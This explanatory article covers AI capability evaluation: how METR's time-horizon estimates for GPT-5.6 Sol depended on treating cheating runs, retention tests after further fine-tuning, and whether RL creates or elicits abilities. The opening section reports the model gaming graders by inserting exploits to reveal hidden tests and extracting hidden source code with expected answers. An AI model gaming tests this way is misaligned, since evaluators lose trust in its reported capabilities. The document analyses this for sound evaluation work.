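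METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

To see what each rule measures, suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task. It succeeds without cheating in two, fails without cheating in three, and passes by cheating in five.

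| Cheating runs | Success rate on the invented task | METR's estimate | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 2/10 = 20% | 11.3 hours | How often does the model do the task within the rules? |
| Discarded | 2/5 = 40% | 71 hours | How often does it succeed when it keeps to the rules? |
| Count as successes | 7/10 = 70% | over 270 hours | How often does it get a pass by any means? |

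None of these figures measures how often the model would succeed if it could not cheat. That rate would be 20% if all five cheating runs would otherwise have failed and 70% if they would all have succeeded, so it lies somewhere in that range, provided that the evaluators caught all the cheating. Discarding the cheating runs gives 40%, which would be right if cheating were unrelated to the model's chances of honest success. But a model may well cheat mostly when it is stuck, in which case 40% is too high.

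The time horizon magnifies these differences because it depends on where the success rate crosses 50%. On the invented task, the rate is below 50% under two of the rules and above it under the third. If a model passes more than half of even the longest tasks, the estimate has to be extrapolated beyond them. METR's tasks take people from a few minutes to a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so 270 hours is far outside the range they can test.

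METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The figures depend heavily on which runs METR identified as cheating and how it treated them, and discarding those runs left no data for several informative long tasks. METR also thinks the prompts in the harness and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

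To get a better estimate, METR would have to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. It could then use legitimate attempts instead of guesses about the cheating runs, unless the model found new loopholes.

Exploiting a grader can also take considerable skill. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Neither exploit is evidence that the model can do the work those tasks were meant to test. The exploits are more relevant to a safety team worried about models breaking into computer systems, but testing whether a model can break into a defended network would require separate tasks and a separate grader, because these test environments were poorly protected.

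## Testing again after further training

Suppose the coding model also repairs new bugs in unfamiliar harnesses, and a second grader agrees that the repairs work. Another team then takes over the model and trains it to follow everyday instructions. A score at handoff can't show whether the model will keep its bug-fixing skill after that training.

### How a retention test works

In a retention test, the team scores the model at handoff, trains a copy on something unrelated, and scores the copy on the same items. If the coding model repairs 70% of new bugs at handoff and 50% after instruction tuning, its score has dropped by 20 points. The 50% is the relevant score for a customer who will only use the instruction-tuned version.

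The loss alone doesn't show whether the first training left the skill fragile or the second would have damaged it in any model. To find out, the team puts a control through the same later stage. The best control is a model that reached a similar score by a different route, for example by practising on more bugs with fewer repeats of each. If h is a model's score at handoff and a is its score after the later stage, the coding model's extra loss is

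(h − a) for the coding model, minus (h − a) for the control.

If the coding model's bug-fixing score falls from 70% to 50% after the later stage and the control's falls from 70% to 68%, the coding model has lost 18 points more than the control, and the coding model's own training is the likely cause. If the control also falls to 50%, the later stage probably harms bug-fixing regardless of how a model learnt it.

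The base model is a poorer control because it has fewer successes to lose. If its score falls from 20% to 14%, the coding model has lost 14 percentage points more than the base model. But the base model has lost 30% of its successes and the coding model 29%, so by that measure they are about equally fragile. The team should decide in advance whether to compare the percentage points lost or the share of successes lost.

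Extra loss is noisier than a single change because it combines four scores. With 200 bugs, one attempt at each and scores near 70%, the paired rule of thumb gives it a standard error of 3.2 × √2 = 4.6 points, if the two models' errors are independent. The test can establish an extra loss of 18 points but not one of 5.

### Drilling on the same solutions

Some recipes for teaching a model to reason train it repeatedly on a few worked solutions. Two well-known ones, s1 and LIMO, use a thousand or fewer and go over them 5 and 15 times, respectively. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) tested whether such repetition leaves the reasoning fragile. The study is a September 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but Sheikh registered 70 predictions before collecting the data and lists the 17 that failed.

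The starting point was Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model that already solved 94.7% of the test problems when it reasoned before answering. Sheikh trained it on its own correct solutions to other mathematics problems. These taught it nothing new, so any later difference between the trained models had to come from how the training presented the solutions. Three models each received 140 updates of 32 examples:

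- The drilled model saw 579 solutions, one per problem, 7.7 times each on average.
- The once-trained model saw 4,480 different solutions once each.
- The fresh-solution model visited the drilled model's 579 problems just as often, but with a different correct solution at nearly every visit.

Each model then went through several later stages. The realistic one was a single pass (an epoch) over 8,544 everyday instructions, at the same learning rate as the reasoning training. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Two stress tests ran for only 20 updates but at three times that rate. One used 640 of the same instructions, and the other used programming puzzles with bare answers, which teaches a model to answer without reasoning. The test set was 221 of the harder MATH-500 problems, with four attempts at each:

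| Model | Handoff | One epoch of instructions | Stress test, instructions | Stress test, bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 94.7% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Drilled | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Once-trained | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

Before the later training stage, the drilled and once-trained models had scores too similar to tell them apart. After one epoch of training on ordinary instructions, the drilled model's score fell by 9.6 points more than the once-trained model's (95% interval 6.9 to 12.4). It also ended well below the base model's score, so the later stage removed some of the ability the model had before any of this training.

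The drilled model was trained on fewer problems than the once-trained model, and on each text more often. The fresh-solution model was trained on equally few problems and was unharmed at every stage, which points to the repeated texts as the cause. A few repeats did no harm to this model, which still scored 94.0% after 3.3 passes over the same solutions followed by the instruction stress test.

Sheikh found the same pattern when the solutions came from a stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and in two other models that learnt from their own solutions. However, the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, because it varied a great deal between runs. Under the instruction stress test, the extra loss was 36.2 points in the first run, 61.1 and 48.9 in two repeat runs, and 12.6 for a second set of drilled solutions. These four values average 39.7 with a standard deviation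 of 20.7, which gives a 95% interval for the average of about 7 to 73 points. The first run's interval, 31.9 to 40.4, is much narrower because it accounts only for variation from the choice of test problems.

Another experiment is closer to the coding team's case because it includes a model trained by RL. On an arithmetic puzzle, that model fell from 78.1% to 74.7% after the bare-answer stage, while two models trained on 579 of its solutions each fell by about 70 points. This is only weak evidence that skills from RL last, because the RL run had added little skill that could be lost, raising the score by only half a point from 77.6%.

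### Choosing the later stage

If the team knows what the next team will do, it should copy that recipe. Otherwise it has to choose the data, the length and the learning rate itself, and the result can depend heavily on the choice. This is the drilled model's extra loss over the once-trained model for different amounts of instruction tuning:

| Learning rate | 20 updates | 60 updates | 267 updates (one epoch) |
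|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reasoning training | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 9.6 points |
| Three times as high | 36.2 points | 55.2 points | not run |

The learning rate mattered far more than the number of updates. Twenty updates at the higher rate reduced the skill nearly three times as much as sixty at the lower rate, although the product of rate and updates was the same. A claim that a skill "survives instruction tuning" therefore means little if the learning rate isn't given.

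A harsh stage of further training can break models that would survive any normal use. Sheikh ran the instruction stress test on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the drilled version fell from 94.9% to 50.8%. The untrained base model fell just as far, from 96.0% to 48.1%, so the drop alone doesn't show that drilling caused the damage. But the base model isn't a fair control, because a control should enter the later stage in the same technical state as the model under test. All the training in this study used LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that change while the original weights stay fixed. The base model entered the later stage with a new adapter, while the trained models continued with their own. The once-trained model, which kept its adapter as the drilled one did, fell only to 91.0%.

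The later training stage can also be too mild. A model that learns nothing from it will keep all its old skills, but this doesn't show that those skills are durable. To address this, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, run the later stage at several learning rates and compare how much of the old skill different models keep at the same level of success on the new task. The coding team could do this with three or four rates. If the coding model keeps less of its bug-fixing skill than the control at every level of instruction-following, it is more fragile, and this finding doesn't depend on one arbitrary rate.

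The data used for further training should resemble what the next team will train on, but it shouldn't give the model practice at the skill being tested. The examples need to be checked for this. Sheikh used a broad mix of chat examples from sources that weren't about mathematics, but a search for mathematical patterns matched 10.4% of the examples, mostly code tasks and school-level word problems.

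The team also has to decide whether the later stage will include replay, mixing in some of the earlier training data. In the 60-update stage at the lower rate, when Sheikh replaced 2 of the 32 examples in each batch with the model's old solutions, the extra loss dropped from 13.1 points to 1.1. A developer can replay its own data, but an outside company that downloads the model usually can't, so a test of what happens when outside companies train the model should leave replay out.

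### Free and forced reasoning

All of Sheikh's scores above are for forced reasoning, in which the evaluation software opens the model's reasoning block, the part of the response where it works through the problem, so that the model can't skip straight to an answer. In free answering, the software doesn't open the block, and the model can start its response with or without reasoning.

After the instruction stress test, none of the 9-billion-parameter models that Sheikh checked opened the reasoning block in free answering, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. The drilled and once-trained models were 9.7 points apart in free answering, compared with 35.4 points under forced reasoning. Free accuracy hid most of the difference in reasoning ability because both models had stopped reasoning when they answered freely.

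Which score to use depends on the deployment. The table above counts the once-trained model as unharmed, which is correct for a company whose software always opens the reasoning block. But in free answering, the model's accuracy fell by more than 60 points from 94.1%. Free accuracy combines how often a model tries with how often it succeeds when it tries, which Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability keeps separate. An evaluator who reports only free accuracy will mistake the lost habit for a lost skill, and one who reports only the score with the reasoning block opened will miss the loss.

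Even with the block opened, the model's median response after the bare-answer stage was only 103 tokens long, against 1,294 for the once-trained model. Sheikh therefore appended "Wait" whenever a response ended early or without a final answer, up to eight times, and let the model continue. This recovered 41% of the extra loss after the instruction stress test but only 6.5% after the bare-answer stage. By the criterion Sheikh had registered, such a small recovery meant that the competence was gone, but the next experiment overturned that conclusion.

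### Suppressed or erased

A relearning test measures how much training a model needs to recover a lost skill. If a few updates are enough, the later training stage probably suppressed the skill but left most of what the skill depends on in place. If the model needs about as much training as it did the first time, the skill may have been erased.

The score for such a test is the share of the gap that k updates close:

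R_k = (a_k − a₀) / (a_ref − a₀),

where a₀ is the broken model's accuracy before retraining, a_k is its accuracy after k updates, and a_ref is the accuracy of the once-trained model after the same later stage. Sheikh retrained the drilled models on correct solutions to problems that no model had trained on:

| What broke the drilled model | Before | 1 update | 5 updates | 20 updates | R₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
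| Stress test, instructions | 59.3% | 84.7% | 93.9% | 94.3% | 0.98 |
| Stress test, bare answers | 22.5% | 51.0% | 92.8% | 93.3% | 0.97 |

In the first row, R₅ is (93.9 − 59.3) / (94.7 − 59.3), or 0.98, so five updates, containing only 160 examples, closed 98% of the gap. A model trained on gpt-oss-120b's solutions recovered from 1.1% to 91.5% in the same number of updates. Sheikh had decided beforehand that closing three quarters of the gap in five updates would mean the skill was suppressed.

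Retraining on a skill may teach it, so a fast recovery is evidence of suppression only if the same updates wouldn't teach the skill to a model that never had it. Suppose the coding model falls from 70% to 40% after instruction tuning, and five updates on new bugs bring it back to 68%, while the control stays at 70%. R₅ is then 28/30, or 0.93. If the same five updates raise the base model from 20% to only 25%, most of the recovery must come from something the coding model had kept. If they raise it to 65%, the updates can account for nearly all of the recovery.

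Sheikh couldn't make that comparison because the base model could already do the mathematics. Sheikh instead used a format-only control, training the broken models on the base model's answers to general chat prompts. These answers show how to open a reasoning block, reason in it and close it, but only 1–1.5% of the prompts were worked mathematical word problems. Twenty updates of this training closed 98% of the gap after the instruction stress test and 97% after the bare-answer stage. So few word problems could hardly have taught the model competition mathematics, so Sheikh dropped the claim that the model had lost more than a habit.

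The base model wrote the chat answers, so besides restoring a format, training on them may pull the drilled model back towards the base model in general and undo the drilling. The control does not separate these effects, but using chat answers in the same format from a different model would help to do so. Under either explanation, the drilled model still had its mathematical ability.

LoRA partly guarantees this because it leaves the original weights unchanged. Removing the adapter restores a model that scores 94.7%. In the experiment, the skill also returned quickly with the adapter in place. Relearning might take longer after full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

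The difference between suppression and erasure matters to a developer who can train on 160 more examples and to a safety team that hopes further training has removed a dangerous skill, but not to a user who fine-tunes the model once and stops. A slow recovery is weaker evidence of erasure than a fast one is of suppression, because the retraining data or the learning rate may have been wrong.

### A skill the base model lacked

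The mathematics experiments concern an ability the model had from the start. The coding team hopes its model has learnt something new, so Sheikh's other experiment is more relevant to them.

The task was to multiply two five-digit numbers written in base 7, using at most 2,048 tokens. The base model could do such multiplications at greater length. With 8,192 tokens it solved 75% of a small sample of five problems, with four attempts at each. Within the 2,048-token limit it solved 0.2% of 300 problems. A program supplied worked solutions that averaged 871 tokens, so what the training had to teach was a short procedure. Sheikh again trained three models, with the same numbers of problems and repetitions as before, and put them through 60 updates of instruction tuning at the lower rate and the instruction stress test:

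| Model | Handoff | After the gentler stage | After the stress test | Share of handoff score lost in the gentler stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 37.9% | 26.6% | 0.1% | 30% |
| Once-trained | 66.3% | 50.8% | 0.4% | 23% |
| Fresh-solution | 58.1% | 38.7% | 0.4% | 33% |

Almost everything here differs from the mathematics results. This time repetition did visible harm at handoff, where the drilled model scored 28.4 points below the once-trained model. It is unclear whether repetition also made the skill more fragile. In the gentler stage, the drilled model lost fewer points than the once-trained model (11.3 against 15.5) but a somewhat larger share of what it had learnt. Fresh solutions, which had prevented all the damage in mathematics, gave no protection, and the model trained on them lost the most by both measures.

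The result of the comparison also depends on the choice of measure. Sheikh had registered a criterion that used only the scores after the later stage. By that criterion the drilled model broke, ending 24.2 points below the once-trained one, but the gap had been even larger at handoff. Sheikh reports both readings and interprets the gap as a difference in learning.

The best recipe's results matter most for judging whether fine-tuning produces a stable new capability. The once-trained mathematics model scored 94.6% both before and after the gentler stage. The once-trained multiplication model lost nearly a quarter of its successes in the same stage, and the stress test eliminated the skill in all three models.

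The token limit makes "wiped out" a little ambiguous, because a model that went back to the base model's long-winded method would fail within 2,048 tokens even if it could still multiply. Testing the same checkpoints with 8,192 tokens would show whether they had lost the ability to multiply or only the shorter method. The relearning tests covered only the mathematics models, so it is also unclear whether the short procedure was suppressed or erased. One synthetic task with one run per recipe is weak evidence for a general rule that new skills are fragile.

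### Measurements at handoff that predict later results

A retention test requires extra training. If the next stage is a long RL run, repeating that run from every candidate checkpoint may take too much compute. Teams therefore tend to continue from the checkpoint with the best score, which can favour repetition.

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found that repeated training on a small dataset can improve reasoning more than a single pass over a larger one. They kept the number of updates fixed and varied how many worked solutions the model saw and how often. Olmo3-7B, trained 128 times on 400 solutions, beat the same model trained once on 51,200 by 12 to 26 points on two years of AIME problems and the GPQA science questions. Sixteen passes over 3,200 solutions were already about as good, averaging 38.5% against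 17.2% for the single pass. The smaller Qwen3-4B's average peaked at 29.1% with eight passes and fell to 12.4% with 128.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the models learning to finish their answers. They finished 24% of them after one pass and 89% after 32 passes. If those rates apply to the averages above, about 70% of the single-pass model's finished answers were correct, compared with under half of the 32-pass model's, although the single-pass model probably finished mostly the easier problems.

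Kopiczko and colleagues measured these models right after SFT. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, continued with RL on mathematics, starting from many different SFT checkpoints, and asked which measurements before RL best predicted the score after it. They varied either the amount and repetition of the SFT data or the selection of examples, such as the shortest or longest solutions. These are the rank correlations with the final score, where 1 means that a measurement puts all the checkpoints in the right order:

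| Measured after SFT | Llama3-8B, amount and repetition | Mistral-NeMo-12B, amount and repetition | Llama3-8B, selection | Mistral-NeMo-12B, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Loss on held-out solutions | 0.94 | 0.90 | not comparable | not comparable |

Pass@1 has some use, but relying on it to choose among the top-scoring checkpoints can lead to the wrong choice. Mistral's score after SFT kept rising for up to four passes over the data, while its score after RL stopped improving after two passes. Training on the shortest solutions raised the SFT score quickly but led to a clearly worse score after RL than training on a random selection. Some repetition still helped, since in most experiments training twice on half the examples worked better than training once on all of them, both before and after RL.

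Pass@64 is a sensible predictor because this kind of RL can only reinforce successes that occur. To estimate it, Kang and colleagues sampled n = 256 answers per problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k = 64 contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. A problem with 4 correct answers out of 256 adds almost nothing to pass@1, at 1.6%, but its pass@64 is 69%.

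Held-out loss measures how low a probability the model assigns to correct solutions it hasn't trained on. It rises when a model fits its training texts too closely. Kopiczko and colleagues call it an unreliable guide because in their runs it rose while accuracy improved. Their finding concerns the score when fine-tuning ends and RL begins, so it is compatible with the finding about how much RL can add to that score. Comparing models by held-out loss requires a common set of solutions, so Kang and colleagues couldn't use it for models trained on different selections of data.

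These correlations can't replace a retention test, because the RL stage trained the same skill that was being measured. A model with a high pass@64 may still lose its reasoning ability after fine-tuning on unrelated instructions.

To address that second problem, Sheikh measured how much less probable training made the base model's own solutions. The drilled model assigned them about 10% less probability per token, while the once-trained and fresh-solution models hardly changed. Before any later training, this measure identified every model drilled for the full 7.7 passes. But it also gave a false alarm for a model trained on 4,453 solutions that the base model had written at a low sampling temperature, which favours its most probable choices. This model had moved three quarters as far from the base model as the drilled one, yet neither stress test harmed it. The measure can suggest which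 checkpoints to test first, but it doesn't show how much they will lose.

### Keeping old and new abilities

A retention test on the new skill doesn't show what happened to everything else. The fine-tuning may have damaged older abilities before handoff, and the later stage may damage them further. The coding team can separate these losses by adding a second test, say of history questions, and scoring three checkpoints on both:

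| Test (invented numbers) | Base model | Handoff | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bugs | 20% | 70% | 50% |
| History questions | 60% | 52% | 51% |

Here the RL run lowered the model's history score by 8 points. Instruction tuning then lowered its bug-fixing score by 20 points and barely changed its history score, so it damaged the new skill more than the older one. If the history score had also collapsed, instruction tuning would probably have been too harsh for the model as a whole. Kopiczko and colleagues ran the first half of this check on MMLU. Both of their training methods lowered the score, but repeated training on 200 solutions lowered it less than a single pass over a larger set with the same number of updates.

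Feng and colleagues tracked old and new abilities through all three stages in models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. In one series of experiments, they pretrained a model on general web text, trained it on texts about music, and then fine-tuned it on chemistry. They varied how much of the music data they also mixed into pretraining. The models were too small for meaningful test scores, so the researchers measured the loss on held-out texts.

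When music training continued until it stopped helping, all the models had nearly the same loss on music at handoff, before the chemistry stage. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more music during pretraining retained more of their music performance. Seeing more music in total was not the only reason. With a fixed amount of music data, saving all of it for the music training stage gave the best result at handoff, but the best result after chemistry required using some of it in pretraining.

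They explain this with a simplified network of two linear layers, where the strength of a feature is the product of two weights and the update to each weight is proportional to the other. If both weights are zero, neither can change. A model pretrained without any music therefore has no separate music feature, and it has to learn music by changing features that it also uses for other subjects. Chemistry training then changes those features again. A model trained on some music early has a separate music feature, which chemistry training doesn't change as long as the chemistry texts don't activate it. The mathematics depends on this assumption, but in real models any two kinds of text will activate many of the same features.

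This account would fit Sheikh's results, though neither study tested the connection. Pretraining had presumably included a lot of competition mathematics, and the model kept that ability unless drilling had disturbed it. Pretraining had probably not included a short procedure for multiplying in base 7, and every model that learnt one lost part of it in the gentler stage.

By the time the coding team runs a retention test, it can no longer change the pretraining data. Feng and colleagues found two measures that also helped in the second stage. One was to replay general text as 1% of the data, and the other was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that the model can't rely too much on any of them. Replay helped the new skill less in the larger model. All of these experiments used SFT in the later stages, so the coding team would have to use its own retention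 test to check whether either measure protects a skill that comes from RL.

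## Deciding whether training created the ability or brought it out

Suppose the coding model has done well in all the earlier tests. It repairs new bugs in unfamiliar harnesses, a second grader accepts the repairs, and most of the skill survives instruction tuning. The RL run may have taught the model to repair programs, or the base model may already have been able to, and the run only made it do so more often. To find out, the team has to test the base model as thoroughly as it tested the trained one.

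### Giving the base model a fair chance

The base model scored 20% with one attempt per bug and the RL run's prompt, which may not suit it. A model fresh from pretraining has learnt to continue text, so it may respond to a bug report by writing another bug report. A few solved examples in the prompt would show it what to do. As with checkpoints, the team should use a separate set of bugs to choose the best prompt.

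The two models should also get the same number of tokens. Suppose the base model uses 5,000 tokens per attempt and the trained model uses 20,000. The base model can then make four attempts with the tokens the trained model uses for one. If it solves every bug 20% of the time, at least one of the four attempts will succeed on 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the bugs. Repeated attempts alone would then account for 39 of the 50 points that the team gained from training. A customer benefits from the extra attempts only if something, such as the project's own tests, can identify the repair that works.

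Besides comparing at equal cost, the team can check whether the base model ever succeeds, which takes many attempts per bug. It can estimate pass@k with the formula that Kang and colleagues used. If one of four attempts is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%, because three of the six possible pairs leave out the correct attempt.

### What a high pass@k can hide

At large k, pass@k is a poor measure of reliability. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@256 of 92%. If training raises its success rate to 90%, its pass@256 rises by only 8 points, although the model has gone from nearly useless to fairly dependable on that problem.

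A second problem is that guessing can raise pass@k. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random is right once in a thousand attempts on average. Its pass@256 is 23% and its pass@1,024 is 64%. On AIME 2024, 64% would be about 19 of the 30 problems.

Repeated guessing helps a model only if its guesses vary. If there are 1,000 possible answers, 1,024 random guesses cover about 641 of them, while repeating the same wrong answer covers only one. RL usually makes a model's outputs more alike, so at large k, lucky guesses probably help the base model more than the trained one.

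The estimate is also noisiest when k equals the number of attempts sampled, because each problem then counts as either solved or unsolved. With 1,024 attempts, a problem that the model solves on average once in 1,024 tries has a 63% chance of counting as solved.

### The evidence that RL sharpens existing abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

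The base models received the training prompt without solved examples. A better prompt would probably have raised their scores, so this choice exaggerates the gain at k = 1 but makes the result at large k more convincing.

In one experiment, they followed Qwen2.5-7B through a longer run on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on another 821:

| Training steps | Practised, pass@1 | Practised, pass@256 | Held-out, pass@1 | Held-out, pass@256 |
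|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the held-out problems, pass@1 nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. The fall has a standard error of about 1.6 points by the paired rule of thumb, so chance in the test is unlikely to explain it, though this is a single training run. The table also shows the effect of practice, since after step 150 pass@1 rose by another 16.4 points on the practised problems but only 3.2 on the held-out ones.

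The narrowing is much less clear in shorter runs. Yue and colleagues also compared six RL algorithms, apparently after 150 steps. Three of the six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the held-out problems, and all six did on MATH-500. These differences are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign in them that RL had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve by then.

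The lists of solved problems are also good evidence that RL enabled the model to solve few new problems. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model never did and missed four that the starting model had solved. The lists are poor evidence that RL made the model unable to solve old problems, because the losses are few enough to be due to chance. If each of the four differences on AIME were equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the same one an eighth of the time.

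Yue and colleagues checked whether the models' correct answers came from guessing. They removed AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18, and read the solutions to the hardest ones that the models had solved. After excluding one unclear case from the base model, they found sound reasoning for five of its six problems and for four of the trained model's six. On school mathematics the counts were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. So the base model can reason its way to some answers that it rarely gets right, but a difference of one AIME problem is too small to show which model can solve a wider range of problems. Programming provides better evidence on this point, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

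The trained model's answers varied less than the base model's. Sampling the trained model more randomly, until its answers varied about as much, helped it slightly, but the base model still did better.

Yue and colleagues also argue from perplexity that the trained model's ways of reasoning were already present in the base model. The base model assigned the trained model's solutions about as much probability per token as it assigned its own more typical solutions. This test used only two AIME problems, and a per-token average can hide the one step that matters. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens is ordinary except for a single choice that the base model makes once in a million times. That choice adds ln(1,000,000)/1,000 = 0.014 to the average loss, which raises the perplexity by 1.4%. The increase is too small to notice on a chart, yet the base model would almost never produce the solution.

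By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored higher than its base model at every k tested. Imitation extended what the model could do, presumably because the teacher could do things the student couldn't. This differs from the usual view that models copy in supervised training and discover in RL.

These RL runs therefore seem mostly to have made the models more likely to find solutions that the base models could already find within a few hundred attempts. That fits the random-reward experiments, in which Qwen improved without any information about which answers were right. The runs don't show that RL can never add an ability, since they mostly used problems that the base model could already solve sometimes.

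### Judging the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reran the comparison with a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K. It assesses the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, as well as the final answer. They report that RL does extend what models can solve in mathematics and programming.

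Pass@k and CoT-Pass@k can differ greatly. If a base model reaches the right answer 1% of the time, always by faulty reasoning, its pass@256 is 92% and its CoT-Pass@256 is 0%. A trained model that reasons correctly could beat the base model by at most 8 points on pass@256.

The stricter measure depends on how accurately the judge assesses the reasoning, and at large k the judge's mistakes accumulate just as lucky answers do. Suppose the base model reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning in 5% of attempts, and the judge wrongly accepts a tenth of those. Each attempt then has a 0.5% chance of being wrongly counted as a success, and the chance of at least one such error in 256 attempts is about 72%. An evaluator should measure the judge's error rate on solutions with known faults before trusting the result.

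Wen and colleagues also offer a theory of why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Sound reasoning can spread through a training run the same way exploits of a weak grader do. Suppose sound reasoning gives the right answer 80% of the time and unsound reasoning 10%, and 5% of the base model's attempts are sound. In the simple model of training used for exploits, the odds that an attempt is sound grow eightfold per round. After two rounds, 77% of attempts are sound and the score has risen from 13.5% to 64%.

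In this illustration, training improved the model's reasoning but didn't extend the range of problems it could solve. The base model already had a 4% chance of solving each problem by sound reasoning on a single attempt, so it would almost certainly do so at least once in 256 attempts. The claim that RL extends the range of problems models can solve therefore has to rest on the measurements at large K, and for programming these conflict with the results from Yue and colleagues. The conflict may come from differences in the models, the training or the choice of problems. Better judging of mathematical reasoning can't explain it, because the programs were judged by whether they passed their tests.

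### When the base model never succeeds

A cleaner test uses a task that the base model always fails. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language based on Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the program must accept every tape that contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The language was new, so no model could have seen programs written in it during pretraining.

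Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RL, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress because no attempt earned a reward.

Sun and colleagues then started by rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. They then switched back to rewarding only complete success. For about 450 more steps, under 1% of programs succeeded. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the final model solved the whole test set.

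This is strong evidence against the claim that RL can only sharpen what a model already does at an observable rate. But if the base model failed 12,800 attempts in all, its average success rate on those puzzles could have been as high as one in about 4,300. The RL run made 768 attempts per step, or about 346,000 over 450 steps. Even at one success in 10,000, the model would have had about 35 successes to learn from.

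The result may therefore be an extreme case of making a rare success common. But partial credit seems to have been essential, because it brought the model to a point where it could reach complete successes. One general method solves the entire family of puzzles, so they all become easy once the model finds it, which helps explain the sudden rise. A stricter baseline would put several solved HAS puzzles in the base model's prompt. If the base model could then solve new ones, RL would have done something that a longer prompt could also do.

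Sun and colleagues tried training on easier puzzles first instead of giving partial credit, and the choice of puzzles mattered a great deal. Practice on recognising repeated patterns led to near-complete success on HAS, but practice on comparing numbers, which was about as hard, did not. On a harder family of puzzles called PREPEND, the rate of complete success stayed at zero throughout, even with partial credit.

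Evidence on long training runs is also mixed. Yue and colleagues found that more training narrowed the model's reach. Sun and colleagues cite a case in which ProRL, a method for prolonged RL from Liu and colleagues, extended a model's reach on letter puzzles that the base model did badly on. These results are compatible if long training mostly loses rare solutions to problems the base model already handles well and finds new solutions to problems it handles badly. Sun and colleagues also warn that an average over a large mixed set of problems can hide changes on the few that the base model never solves. The coding team should therefore report results separately for the bugs that the base model never fixes.

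### Combining skills that the model already has

A new ability can also be a combination of old ones. Yuan and colleagues taught a model single functions on strings of letters, trained it with RL on combinations of them, and then tested it on deeper combinations. For instance, one function might reverse a string and another might double its last letter. Applying them in that order turns "abc" into "cba" and then "cbaa". *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) summarises their result as showing that RL can teach a model to nest functions in this way.

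Unlike mathematics benchmarks, the design lets the experimenter know which steps the model has learnt and makes lucky guesses very unlikely. A string of ten letters has about 140 trillion possible values, so a guesser has essentially no chance even with a thousand attempts.

It also lets us predict how well the model should do if it can chain its skills. If the model applies each function correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it should get 90% of two-step combinations right, 81% of four-step ones and 66% of eight-step ones. If it scores 10% on two-step combinations before RL, it has the individual skills but can't, or doesn't, combine them. If it scores 78% on four-step combinations after RL on two-step ones, it has learnt to chain functions almost as well as its accuracy on single functions allows.

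Whether that counts as a new ability depends on the baseline. The team can test this by asking the model before RL to write down the string after each function. If that instruction alone raises its score to 78%, the model could already combine the functions, and RL taught it the habit of working step by step.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) extends the experiment with the same 24 functions and ten new ways of routing between them. RL substantially improved accuracy across different depths, even though the reward depends only on the final string. The earlier supervised stage shows the model either single steps or worked combinations, so that any benefit from the examples can be separated from the benefit of RL.

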